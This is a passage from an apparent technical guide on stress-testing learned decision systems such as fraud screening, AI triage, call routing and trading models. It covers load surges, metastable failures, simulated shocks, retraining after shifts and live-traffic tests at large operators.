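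| Utilisation | Any patient, without AI | Flagged | Not flagged | Average saving for patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 40 | 2 | 49 | 36 |
| 95% | 190 | 2 | 235 | 176 |

The software is far more useful in a busy clinic, but its mistakes also do more harm. At 80% utilisation, a sick patient it misses waits about 47 minutes longer than one it flags, and at 95% the difference is nearly four hours, even though the error rate is the same. A test that multiplies the number of errors by a fixed amount of harm per error would therefore underestimate the damage from a surge.

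*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of model's predictions with data from 11,252 scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs, taken at the Chicago hospital before and after it introduced triage software. In working hours, patients with a clot got their first report 22.2 minutes sooner on average with the software (95% confidence interval 6 to 39 minutes), while the model had predicted 29.6 minutes. At nights and weekends, when scans arrived less often, reports came 2.8 minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the model had predicted 2.1 minutes.

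This is good evidence that the benefit depends on load, but weaker evidence for the model's exact predictions. The hospital's records did not show how many radiologists were available. The department said it usually had three or four, and the researchers assumed three. With four, the predicted saving in working hours falls almost to zero. The researchers also had to exclude 5,327 scans that were recorded as completed after they had been reported.

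When triage software prioritises one disease, the patients who lose most may have another urgent disease. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated software that flags a blocked artery in the brain but does not flag bleeding around the brain. As the clinic got busier, patients with a blockage saved more time and patients with a bleed waited longer. At 80% utilisation, the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blockage delayed patients with a bleed by less than about 15 minutes. Settings that flagged many more scans delayed them by up to about 50 minutes and saved less time for patients with a blockage. A fraud team that puts stolen cards first should likewise measure how long its other cases wait.

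### Running a volume test

A volume test sends stored cases through the system faster than they originally arrived.

1. Write down the limits that count as failure, for both delay and decision quality.
2. Build the stream of cases. Replaying a day at double speed makes every card appear to pay twice as often, which changes any input that counts recent payments. Overlaying two days with different customers avoids this.
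3. Choose the pattern. In a *step*, volume jumps and stays high. In a *ramp*, it rises gradually. In a *spike*, it jumps and soon falls back.
4. For each case, record when it arrived, how old its inputs were, whether the model or the fallback rule decided, and when someone acted.
5. Raise the load and repeat until one of the limits fails.
6. Return to the normal load and measure the recovery time.

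The pattern of a volume increase matters more for computers than for people. Suppose 30,000 extra payments reach the fraud-screening system over three days. They could arrive as a step of 10,000 a day, as a ramp of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, or as a spike of 30,000 on the first day. The backlog after three days is 1,800 flags in every case, because the reviewers are busy throughout. But the servers must handle 40,000 payments on the first day of the spike, compared with 20,000 on each day of the step. A team that tested only steps could miss time-outs caused by a spike.

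Testers should combine delay and decision quality in a single measure, such as the share of frauds stopped within a day, because either can look fine while the other gets worse. They should also report the wait that only the slowest 5% of cases exceed rather than the average wait, which can hide long delays.

Raising the load until something fails shows how much room the system has and which limit it reaches first. In the running example, a three-day surge to about 17,900 payments a day produces a backlog of 1,400 flags. But any surge above about 14,400 a day leaves a backlog after 14 days, so the system reaches its recovery limit first. A test that stopped when the surge ended would overstate the safe increase as 79% instead of 44%.

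### A learned policy that ignored its queue

Recovery can also depend on what a learned policy takes into account. *Demonstration of effective UCB-based routing in skill-based queues on real-world data* (van Kempen, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) simulates the call centre of an American bank using its records from 2001. The policy learns which group of agents best resolves each type of call. At regular intervals, it estimates how many calls of each type are coming and how fast each group works, then calculates where to send the calls. A call counts as a success if the agent does not have to transfer it or bring in a colleague.

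The test of the learned policy added three ten-minute surges of 2,000 calls each, at 10 am, 11 am and noon, to a busy day with few agents. With simpler rules, such as serving whoever had waited longest, waiting times returned to their earlier level at about 12:30 pm, about 20 minutes after the last surge ended. With the learned policy, waiting times peaked higher and did not recover until about 3 pm, almost three hours after the last surge.

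The policy was slow because it optimized routes only for future calls. Once a surge ended, the policy's estimate of new arrivals soon fell back to normal, and its routing did not account for the thousands of people already on hold. Van Kempen and colleagues suggest more frequent updates, a more responsive estimate, or including the waiting callers in the calculation. Including them seems the most direct remedy, since a more responsive estimate would also fall back to normal sooner after a surge.

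The learned policy performed best when judged only by successful calls. It achieved 99.1% of the success of an ideal version that knew all the true rates, compared with 96.6% to 98.8% for the simpler rules. Another of the study's experiments varied the time between updates from 1 to 20 minutes on an ordinary day. Longer gaps produced large peaks in waiting time, but the success figure, which measures only the quality of the matches, stayed between 99.1% and 99.3%.

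The surge test covers one day and one invented pattern. The simulation also assumes that no callers hang up. That is reasonable for normal days, when at most 1% hung up, but many more would do so during a long surge, so real queues would probably have cleared sooner under every policy.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

The formula for recovery time assumes that arrivals return to normal when the surge ends, which is not always true. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) describe *metastable failures*, in which a network of computers stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. This often happens because slow answers make users' programs time out and resend their requests, which adds load and causes more time-outs.

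In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports, identified 21 metastable failures and added one from Twitter. Repeated requests kept more than half of them going. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. Some of the reports were vague, so the researchers had to use their judgement. Companies also tend to publish reports only on serious incidents, so the survey can't show how common these failures are.

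Huang and colleagues also extend the theory. A system always recovers by itself if its normal load is below

stable capacity = normal capacity / greatest amplification

Amplification is the factor by which overload can multiply the work or shrink the capacity. If programs may repeat a failed request twice, the work can triple, so the stable capacity is a third of normal capacity. Above that level, the system may run well for years, but a shock that is large and long enough can push it into lasting overload. Operators often accept this risk because keeping the load so low would leave most of their equipment idle.

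The running example is vulnerable to this even with very little amplification. Suppose that, whenever there is a backlog, a tenth of the customers with flagged payments try again, and the model flags the second attempt too. A normal day then brings 715 flags, against a capacity of 700. After the three-day surge, the backlog would never clear, even with new customers back to their normal number. The stable capacity is 700 / 1.1, or 636 flags, just below the usual 650. With a capacity of 800, the stable capacity would be 727, and the backlog would clear in about 22 days.

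Overload can also reduce capacity. In the failure at Twitter, which began during a load test, long queues filled the servers' memory. The servers then spent more time clearing memory, which slowed them down and made the queues longer. Reviewers could face the same problem if they also had to answer calls from customers with held payments. If the calls took up 8% of their time, capacity would drop to 644 flags a day, fewer than arrive on a normal day.

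Removing the original cause is not enough to end such a failure. In more than half of the incidents, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests. Charapko (2024), one of the researchers behind the survey, gives the example of a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. After a spike causes it to fail, it recovers only once the load falls below 500. If a system is still overloaded after the load returns to normal, the tester should therefore keep lowering the load until the system recovers, and record that level. The fraud team may find it easier to break the loop by treating repeated attempts at the same payment as one flag.

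This theory can plausibly be applied to a review team. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) praised the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, because people in health care, control systems and operations research already knew such problems well.

Bronson and colleagues left open how to protect systems against metastable failures that nobody has seen yet. Two short papers propose ways to predict where these failures can occur. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model for checking whether a system has a state it could get stuck in. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services, and shows by example how an engineer can refine a model until it predicts when a service is vulnerable. A fraud team could use the formula for stable capacity, but it would first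 need to find out how many customers retry when their payments are held.

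## Simulating shocks to systems that act over time or keep learning

Customers who retry a held payment add to tomorrow's flagged cases, so the reviewers' speed today affects which cases arrive later. Stored data cannot show how different decisions would have changed what came later, because they record only what followed the decisions actually made. If a car dealer sold ten cars last week at $20,000 each, the records don't show how many would have sold at $22,000, or how many would have been left for this week's customers. Stock control, scheduling and trading all have this problem.

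Fraud screening has the same problem. When a reviewer confirms a fraud, the bank blocks the card, and the thief's next payments never happen. A tester who replays the records with a higher threshold will underestimate fraud, because if a stolen card escapes its first flag, the thief would make further payments that the records do not contain.

A simulator can generate the cases that a different decision would have led to. Its results depend on assumptions about how customers, thieves or suppliers respond, so the tester has to check the simulator before trusting the results.

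### The procedure

A *policy* is any rule for choosing actions, whether a program learned it or a person wrote it. To compare policies under a shock, the tester should:

1. Build a simulator in which each decision changes what happens next, such as the stock left for later customers. Include the delay before the system learns how a decision turned out.
2. Check it against past periods that nobody used to set it up, including a past shock if there was one.
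3. Insert the shock from the scenario sheet, with the warning that the sheet specifies.
4. Run every policy on the same random events.
5. Include a simple rule that the organisation could use instead.
6. Continue well past the end of the shock, and measure the peak loss, the recovery time, the cumulative loss and the share of runs that never recover.

A simulator can match ordinary days perfectly and still be wrong in a shock. The call-centre simulation probably was, because it left out callers who hang up. When nobody knows how people would react, the tester can run several plausible versions of the simulator and check whether the same policy does best in all of them.

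Running policies on the same random events stops one of them from winning because it happened to get better customers. The gain in precision comes from the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose that the profits of two policies each have a standard deviation of $60,000 between runs. If each policy faces separate random events, the difference between their profits has a standard deviation of about $85,000. If both face the same events and their profits have a correlation of 0.9, that falls to about $27,000, so a tenth as many runs give the same precision. The tester should attach the random numbers to particular customers or days. If the policies draw from one shared list instead, a single extra sale under one policy changes the random numbers used for every later event, so the events no longer match.

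### Measuring the damage

The tester can also run each policy on the same random events without the shock. The excess loss in period t is then

xₜ = loss with the shock − loss without it

The peak loss is the largest xₜ, and the cumulative loss is the sum of all the xₜ. The recovery time depends on the width of the band that counts as normal, so the tester should fix that width in advance.

Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, tested a method that infers from how an organisation allocates its resources how much weight it gives to goals such as cost and fairness. The shock was a sudden change in those weights. Cha used synthetic data from two simplified problems, sharing several resources and dispatching power.

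| Problem | Shock size | Peak rise in error | Recovery time (steps) | Cumulative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0 | 20.9 |
| Shared resources | 1.0 | 0.088 | 0 | 28.0 |
| Shared resources | 2.0 | 0.178 | 146 | 39.6 |
| Power dispatch | 0.5 | 0.067 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Power dispatch | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0 | 52.4 |
| Power dispatch | 2.0 | 0.204 | more than 200 | 64.2 |

In the shared-resources problem, doubling the shock from 1 to 2 doubled the peak and raised the burden by 41%, but the recovery time jumped from 0 to 146 steps. Testing only the two smaller shocks would have given no reason to expect this jump. A shock can also do harm when the recovery time is 0. In the power problem, the later error was at least as large as the initial peak after every shock, including the two with a recovery time of 0. In those two cases, the error probably stayed inside the band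 throughout.

After the largest power shock, the system had not met the recovery criterion by the end of the 200-step window. Recording its recovery time as 200 steps, or leaving the case out of an average, would make the system look better than it was.

### A used-car dealer under shocks to demand and supply

*Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) follows most of this procedure, using a simulated dealer that sells budget, mid-range and premium used cars. At the start of each period, the dealer decides how many cars of each class to order. It then sets a price for each customer who arrives. Customers differ in their budget, urgency, sensitivity to price and preferred class. A high price earns more per car but loses some customers, which leaves more stock for later ones.

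A demand shock multiplies the number of arriving customers by a factor above or below 1 and changes the mix of classes they want. In a supply shock, suppliers fill only part of each order and may deliver late. In some versions, they fill 10% of each order for one class, 50% for another and 80% for the third. The policies get no warning of either shock.

Cho and colleagues compared four policies, each combining one of two ordering methods with one of two pricing methods. The simple ordering rule estimates recent demand and orders enough to cover expected sales plus a safety margin. The simple pricing rule adds 30% to what the dealer paid. The learned versions use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more. These versions keep learning throughout the run, including during shocks.

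Each policy ran on the same 30 sets of random events for 3,000 periods. The table gives the average total profit from period 450 onwards, in millions of dollars, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the two fixed-price policies are all narrower than ±1 million.

| Shocks | Simple rules for both | Learned ordering only | Learned pricing only | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520.5 | 526.8 | 648.3 ± 20.2 | 672.8 ± 18.0 |
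| Demand | 517.2 | 522.9 | 667.2 ± 14.4 | 677.1 ± 23.9 |
| Supply | 469.5 | 480.1 | 628.2 ± 32.5 | 609.2 ± 24.5 |
| Demand and supply | 467.3 | 480.0 | 608.7 ± 31.6 | 664.7 ± 22.6 |

Under combined shocks, the policy that learned both prices and orders earned 9.2% more than the next best policy, which learned prices alone. Under supply shocks alone, it earned 3% less on average, though the intervals overlap widely. Cho and colleagues explain that changing orders has little effect while suppliers cannot fill them. Learned pricing accounts for most of the gain in every row, so a dealer who could introduce only one of the two would do better to start with pricing.

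Comparing each policy's profit under shocks with its own profit in the calm market separates resilience from general skill. Under combined shocks, the policy that learned both decisions lost 1.2% of its profit, the policy that learned only pricing lost 6.1%, and the simple rules lost 10.2%.

Much of the loss came after the shock ended. At the end of a combined shock, the policy that learned both decisions was earning $245,000 per period. In the first five periods after the shock it earned $109,000, presumably because stock had run down and new cars had not yet arrived. By the end of the recovery window it was earning $341,000.

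Cho and colleagues measure recovery as the rise in profit from the start of the recovery window to its end, so a policy can score well if its profit collapses first. That did not happen here, since the policy that learned both decisions had higher profit than learned pricing at both ends of the window. But a tester who uses this measure should also report the low point in profit.

A further experiment imposed a combined shock for 300 periods. During it, profit per period was $210,100 with both decisions learned, 11.8% more than the $187,900 with learned pricing alone. Learned ordering alone earned $160,100 and the simple rules $152,100. To find out whether the two kinds of learning help each other, Cho and colleagues calculated

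extra gain = both learned − pricing only − ordering only + neither

This gives 210.1 − 187.9 − 160.1 + 152.1 = 14.2, or $14,200 per period, with a confidence interval from −$5,200 to $33,600. During the recovery, the extra gain was $53,400, with an interval from $30,400 to $76,400. The evidence that the two decisions need to adapt together is therefore much stronger for the recovery than for the shock.

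It is uncertain how far these results carry over to a real dealer. The customers' behaviour is based on modelling assumptions, and a fixed 30% markup is a weak baseline in a market with strong seasons. A rule that raised prices in the busy months might have closed part of the gap. The learned policies also trained for almost nine simulated years before scoring began, if a period is a week, as the 52-period seasonal cycle suggests. A real dealer would have to do that training in a simulator, which might not resemble the market.

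The learned policies' results also varied much more between runs. The intervals imply a standard deviation between runs of about $60 million for the policy that learned both decisions under combined shocks, compared with little more than $1 million for the simple rules. Matched events remove the variation caused by which customers turn up but not the variation caused by training, so a company that trains only once could get a result well above or below the average. A run one standard deviation below the average would still have beaten the simple rules easily, but it would have fallen slightly short of the average for learned pricing alone.

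Cho and colleagues also prove that, under idealised learning, the average gap between their policies and the best possible pair shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T periods. This guarantee applies to the average over the whole run, so it does not limit the loss in any one shock.

### Announced and surprise shocks in a factory

In the used-car study, no policy received any warning. *SkillChain-Gym* (Sanoja, 2026) tested how much a warning helps, using a simulated factory with four workers, two products and three skills. Workers can make a product only if they hold a certificate in the skill it needs. Training uses hours that would otherwise go to production, and skills fade without practice. A worker starting with no skill needs a little over 12 hours of training, about a shift and a half, to earn a certificate.

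The shock is a new product that needs a skill no worker is certified in. It either appears in the demand forecast before production has to start (the announced version) or arrives without warning at a random point in the 60-shift run (the surprise version). The adaptive policies use the forecast and the backlog to predict shortages and train workers in response. The static plan spends 80 hours on cross-training in the first five shifts and then doesn't respond to events. Sanoja wrote all of these policies by hand, so the results don't yet show how a learned policy would perform.

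When the shock was announced, adaptive training cost less than the static plan in all 50 paired runs. When it was a surprise, the two main adaptive policies cost less in 21 and 23 of 50 runs, roughly a tie. A slower adaptive policy also cost less in all 50 announced runs, but in only one of the 50 surprise runs. A test that mistakenly revealed the shock in advance would have hidden the slower policy's weakness.

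The tie depends on which static plan the tester chose. Static plans with only 40 or 60 hours of training beat the two main adaptive policies in 48 or 49 of the 50 surprise runs. They secured the certificates that mattered with less lost production. But Sanoja points out that the static plans had an unfair advantage, because their design already included the skills the shocks would require. A real factory might train its workers in the wrong skills.

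One adaptive policy also did worse than necessary for a reason unrelated to training. It gave all available hours to whichever product had the largest shortage, which left none for the other and made the backlog swing back and forth. Dividing the hours in proportion to need, with the same training rule, reduced costs in 45 of 50 surprise runs. A detail like this can easily determine which of two policies does better in a comparison.

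Sanoja then varied the spare capacity that remained once the new product had arrived. These results are for the policy that shares hours in proportion, when total demand after a surprise launch takes 30 labour-hours a shift:

| Spare hours per shift | Runs that recovered | Average recovery time in those runs | Runs that did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 32.3 shifts | 47 of 50 |
| 1 | 76% | 15.1 shifts | 12 of 50 |
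| 2 | 98% | 8.9 shifts | 1 of 50 |
| 8 | 96% | 9.2 shifts | 2 of 50 |

With demand at 24 hours a shift, the recovery rates were 24%, 96%, 98% and 100%. Most of the benefit comes from the first hour or two of slack, and the next six add almost nothing. A tester also needs to count failures separately, because the average recovery time of 32.3 shifts in the top row covers only the three runs out of 50 that recovered.

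Some of the runs that did not recover may have run out of time. In Sanoja's 50 surprise runs, 19 of the shocks began in shift 36 or later, leaving at most 24 shifts to recover, while runs with one spare hour took an average of 15 shifts. Running every simulation for the same number of shifts after its shock would show which ones were stuck.

### Learned components inside databases

Databases can also use trained models internally. A learned index, for example, predicts where a record sits in a sorted file, so the database can go almost straight to it. If a sale suddenly fills the file with new orders, the predictions become less accurate and each search takes longer. Retraining the index corrects this but uses computing time when customers need it.

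Average speed can hide a temporary slowdown. Suppose a database with learned components answers 10,000 queries a second for 55 minutes, but only 1,000 a second for the five minutes after the workload changes. Its hourly average is 9,250, which looks better than a conventional database's steady 9,000, although its customers had five minutes of very slow service. A tester should therefore plot the speed over time and include the cost of retraining. *Towards a Benchmark for Learned Systems* (2021) and *NeurBench* (2025) propose benchmarks for learned components of this kind.

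### Language models that make decisions

Companies also use language models to choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a support request to the right team. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on several kinds of changes in the cases they handle, including a different mix of news topics, unfamiliar subjects and requests that fit none of the options.

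Accuracy fell most on unfamiliar subjects. The smaller model dropped from 73% on familiar tasks to 18% on banking queries with 77 possible answers, and the larger model dropped from 91% to 55%. Changing the mix of news topics had a smaller effect. The larger model got 92% right when the most common topic was 10 times as frequent as the rarest, and 86% when it was 100 times as frequent. Saeed and colleagues conclude that this kind of shift does not reduce accuracy, but their baseline is an average over four tasks, which are harder on average than sorting news. The drop from 92% to 86% on the same task suggests that an extreme mix does reduce accuracy somewhat.

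The change in mix was also the hardest to detect. Saeed and colleagues fed the models 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 shifted ones. Detectors that monitored the model's confidence, or how unusual each case looked, almost never detected a new mix of topics, because each article was still ordinary. Another test compared how often the model had chosen each answer in the last 50 cases with the usual frequencies. It detected 95% of these shifts for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 cases, but it also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of streams without a shift.

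Fifty cases would be far too few for fraud screening. In the running example, the system flags about three of 50 payments on a normal day and about five when the fraud share has tripled, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same test would need a window of thousands of payments.

Saeed and colleagues' results show how a change in the mix of cases can change the volume of work for a company's staff, although the study did not vary the number of cases. Their system declines to answer when it judges the risk of error too high, and a company would normally pass those cases to its staff. With a target error rate of 10%, the system based on the larger model declined 7% of familiar cases and an average of 40% of shifted ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the staff would receive about 400 instead of about 70. A test that reported only the accuracy of the answered cases would not show this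 increase. Even with so many refusals, the error rate exceeded the target in 6 of 27 tests.

### Wrong again when normality returns

A system that retrains during a shock can adapt to conditions that are about to end. Suppose the fraud model estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent, and the system flags every payment above about 5%. Fraud then rises from 2% to 6% of payments, and the bank retrains the model on the new data. The retrained model roughly triples each payment's estimated odds of fraud, which is correct while the shock lasts.

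When fraud falls back to 2%, the model's scores are too high. With scores distributed as in the flag-quota example, it now flags about 12% of legitimate payments instead of 5%. That makes about 1,330 flags a day for 700 places, so the backlog grows by about 630 flags a day. This is slightly faster than when volume doubled, even though volume and fraud are both back to normal. The share of frauds flagged has risen from 80% to 90%, so a manager who watched only that figure would think the model had improved.

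Delayed labels make the problem worse. If most fraud labels take a month to arrive, the model learns about a four-day shock weeks after it ends. The length of the training window also matters: the November sale on the scenario sheet would supply half of the payments in a ten-day window but less than 7% of those in a 90-day window. A short window helps the model adapt quickly but also makes it forget quickly, so it suits a long shock better than a brief one.

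Retraining on data from a shock can be harmful under label shift and concept shift, as in the example above, but not under covariate shift, because the model then learns nothing false from the new data.

Cha compared three ways of responding to changing conditions. In the shared-resources problem, an estimate that never changed had a cumulative loss of 335 after a shock. Starting afresh in every period reduced the loss to 263, but the estimates moved 58 times as much as the true weights. Updating the estimate gradually gave the lowest loss, 197. Gradual updating was also best in the power problem, with a loss of 594 compared with 704 and 708 for the other two methods.

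Saeed and colleagues tested retraining more directly. They trained their models on one new kind of case at a time and, after each stage, measured accuracy on all the earlier kinds. One stage contained no shift, to test whether the system would retrain unnecessarily. Their method mixes old cases into the new training data and accepts an update only if accuracy clearly improves on new cases and falls by no more than 5 percentage points on old ones.

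With the smaller model, this method reached an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other methods. Leaving out the old cases lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while accepting every update lowered it by only 1.2. With the larger model, the method was slightly less accurate than the others, at 79.9% compared with 80.3% to 81.2%. It rejected a useful update in all three runs because 80 test cases were too few to confirm gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points.

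The limit of 5 points would be much too loose for the fraud-screening system. Losing 5 points of accuracy on 10,000 payments a day means 500 more errors a day, and if they were all false alarms, the reviewers would receive 1,150 flags instead of 650. The bank should set the limit in flags rather than accuracy.

The used-car simulation is more reassuring. Cho and colleagues found that learned pricing added $52,300 per period before the 300-period shock and $54,900 after conditions returned to normal, so learning through the shock did no visible lasting harm. But the simulated dealer saw immediately whether each customer bought a car, while a bank may wait weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent.

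A test for this problem should therefore run from normal conditions into the shock and back, with the real retraining schedule and label delay. The tester can compare the retrained model with one that stays frozen and one that retrains on a mixture of old and new cases. If the bank keeps the old model available, it can switch back when the shock ends.

### Many systems reacting alike

Tests of one system usually assume that the rest of the world does not respond to it. This assumption is reasonable for a single car dealer but not for a market in which many firms use similar models. If these firms all sell when prices fall, their sales push prices down further and cause more selling.

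The Bank of England was using scenario analysis and simulations to test the risks that AI poses to the financial system, the Singaporean news outlet CNA reported in April 2026. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden wrote in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs when markets are under stress. As CNA reported it, the letter gave no results. Earlier that month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had said that firms were not yet using advanced AI, such as autonomous agents, in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

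Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The exercise tests how firms affect one another as well as how each would cope alone. The Bank had made no decision by October.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of interacting agents, and that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. Similar strategies can cause trouble even without AI. The report describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. Market intelligence suggests that some of these funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields when they cut their borrowing.

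Such a simulation could model an invented market with 100 trading systems. Each system sells when the price has fallen by a certain percentage, its trigger, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.05 percentage points. In one version, every system has a trigger of 3%. In the other, the triggers are spread evenly between 1% and 11%.

| Initial fall in price | Final fall, identical triggers | Final fall, varied triggers |
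|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 3% | 8% | 5% |
| 4% | 9% | 7% |

After a 2% fall, the identical systems look safer because none of them sells. After a 3% fall, they all sell at once and the price drops by 8%. A regulator who tested only the 2% fall would prefer the market with identical systems, even though it is more dangerous. A firm that tested its own system alone would learn even less, because a single sale only turns a 3% fall into a 3.05% fall.

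Real trading systems buy as well as sell, and they learn from one another's behaviour, so these figures can't be used to estimate the size of an actual crash. A useful simulation would vary how similar the systems are, how fast they act and how far each sale moves the price. Firms may not want to reveal their models to competitors, so a regulator is probably better placed than any one firm to run the simulation.

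Banks that buy their fraud model from the same supplier could have a similar problem. A customer whose payment is held at one bank may try a card from another, where the same model flags the payment again. Each bank would see a rise in flags that it could not explain from its own records, and a simulation of a single bank would leave out that rise.

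## Testing a system that is already in use

Testing a system in use can reveal problems that a simulator misses, because a simulator contains only what its builders thought to include. For example, two services may share a database that everyone has forgotten they share, or a reviewer may take twice as long over online payments. But mistakes during these tests may affect real customers, so it makes sense to start with the least risky kind of test and use riskier kinds only to learn what the safer ones can't show.

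### From replay to real traffic

The safest option is to replay recorded traffic through a copy of the system, faster than it first arrived or with a different mix. Unlike a reweighted test set, a replay runs the actual software, so it can expose time-outs and bugs. DoorDash, a delivery company, replays past requests through its fraud-rule engine to see what a new rule would have decided. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (2025) describes similar tests on historical data, which can reveal problems that don't show up in an overall average.

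Records are often more complete than the data were at the time, because late entries have since arrived. *Silent running*, also called shadow testing, avoids this problem. The system processes live inputs, including any gaps and delays, but nobody acts on its output. At Uber, a new model runs beside the current one on the same inputs, and engineers compare their predictions. By 2025, more than 75% of the company's critical online uses included this step. DoorDash calls the practice "dark shipping" and lists complicated inputs, scale and correctness in production among the difficulties of launching a fraud model.

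A tester can also subject the silent copy to a sudden change in input, for example by sending it every live payment twice under different card numbers. Customers won't notice as long as the copy has its own servers and databases. But nobody reviews the copy's flags and no customer has a payment held, so the test can't show how reviewers or customers would respond.

A tester can let the system act on a small share of traffic, say 5% of payments, to learn how long reviewers take and whether customers with held payments try again. However, small shares produce little evidence. For a measure with an average of about 0.8, Uber calculated that it needed around 18,000 users in total, with and without the change, to rule out a worsening of more than 3% with 90% confidence. In the running example, a 1% share contains two frauds a day, so a tester would wait 50 days to see 100.

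Testing on a small share of inputs also puts little strain on resources used by the whole system. If the bank lowered the threshold for 5% of payments until they produced twice as many flags, the reviewers would get about 33 more flags a day, and they could handle 50 more.

The tester can strain the shared parts by shifting real traffic so that one part of the system gets more than its usual portion while the total stays the same. Suppose the reviewers work in two equal teams, each with a capacity of 350 flags a day and a normal load of 325. The bank sends all 1,000 online payments to team A, along with 4,000 in-store ones. Online payments now make up 20% of team A's mix, and the team gets 374 flags a day. Team B gets 276, so it can take 74 more if team A needs help.

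This tests real staff on real cases, but the tester can only use existing traffic. With two equal teams, neither can receive more than double its normal volume. The test also cannot overload both teams at once, as a national sale would.

### Facebook's Kraken

Facebook has shifted traffic on a much larger scale. *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that had been moving live user traffic between data centres for three years, on a service with 1.7 billion users. Facebook used live traffic because users' behaviour and the software both changed constantly, so any model of capacity soon went out of date.

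Replaying logs in a test environment would have provided a realistic workload, but a replayed request must not send a real message or change a real account. Engineers therefore have to replace some services with stubs, which accept a request and do nothing. Stubs are hard to keep up to date when the code changes every day. They also take load off services that might otherwise have failed, so the test can miss those failures.

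Kraken changes the weights that determine where requests go. One set of weights divides traffic among regions, another among clusters of servers within a region, and a third among the servers in a cluster. To test a cluster, Kraken raises that cluster's weight so that more users' requests go to it. The first increases are about 15% each. Every five minutes, Kraken checks the cluster's health and chooses the next step. As the health measurements approach their limits, the steps shrink to as little as 1%. A shift takes about two minutes to show its effect.

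The two main measures for deciding when to stop a test are the response time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed and the rate of fatal errors. Facebook later added others, including the typical queueing delay on web servers and processor use on the busiest cache machines, which keep copies of frequently requested data. The test stops if any measure reaches its limit, ideally before users notice anything. Choosing the measures took much more work than setting the limits. The engineers watched several candidates over tens to hundreds of tests to find the most informative ones, and the limits hardly ever changed after that.

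In one test, a cluster's response times exceeded the limit at 75% utilisation, well below the 93% target. Measurements showed that the servers spent more time waiting for the cache as load rose. Many problems had quick fixes, such as adding capacity or changing how the load was balanced, and the engineers redesigned systems only when the benefit justified the work. Early tests stopped at about 70% of theoretical capacity, while later ones routinely passed 90%. *Kraken* reports this as a 20% gain in capacity, although a rise from 70% to 90% is a relative increase of about 29%.

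These are one company's figures about its own tool, but the basic claim is easy to believe because the tests loaded the actual servers. Applying the method to a learned decision system is harder because response times and fatal errors don't measure the quality of decisions. Both can stay normal while an overloaded system's fallback rule lets more fraud through. Automatic fallbacks also made Facebook's systems harder to debug, and its engineers concluded that such mechanisms need their own measurements. For a fraud team, the obvious one is the share of payments that the fallback rule decides.

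Kraken also raises the load gradually, because sudden jumps leave caches without the data that users request. This is sensible when looking for a capacity limit, but a cluster that passes this gradual test at 90% of capacity can still fail if the same load arrives within a minute.

### What large operators have done since

Later tests at Facebook came closer to a sudden shock. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes drain tests, which move all user traffic out of a data centre as if it were failing, so that the others have to absorb it. The company ran several a week, at different times of day and for varying durations. The first ones took more than 10 hours, with many interruptions as engineers discovered new dependencies. By 2018, they could drain all user-facing traffic from any data centre in under 40 minutes, and they had used the same procedures in more than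 100 real outages. Quarterly "storm" tests went further and cut a data centre off from the rest of the company's systems.

Testing single services also became routine. Facebook's *Live Traffic Load-Testing*, the summary of an undated talk, reports 80,000 tests a day across hundreds of services. Xia and Rao (2017) describe a similar approach at LinkedIn in *How LinkedIn determines the capacity limits of its services using live traffic*.

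The most drastic tests so far are run without warning. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting the power to a whole region of data centres at once. Engineers began with regions not yet in production and with "shadow" regions that copy real ones, then moved on to the newest and smallest production regions, and then to large ones. They took no protective steps beforehand and waited as long as they typically would in a real emergency before responding. Most of these tests covered storage and databases, and Meta plans to test regions serving live client traffic next.

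Spare capacity gives little assurance without such tests. Meta surveyed its own monitoring teams and found that every system had spare capacity, but only a few teams regularly checked that it could cover the sudden loss of a large region.

Almost all of this work tests whether computers keep responding to requests. Uber and DoorDash also test models, but mainly to check that a new version is safe to launch. None of these accounts describes an operator shifting live traffic to see whether a model's decisions get worse, so a fraud team that tried it would be adapting a proven method to a new purpose.

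### Safeguards

A live test needs a hypothesis, a limit on exposure, automatic stopping, a tested way back and staff on call.

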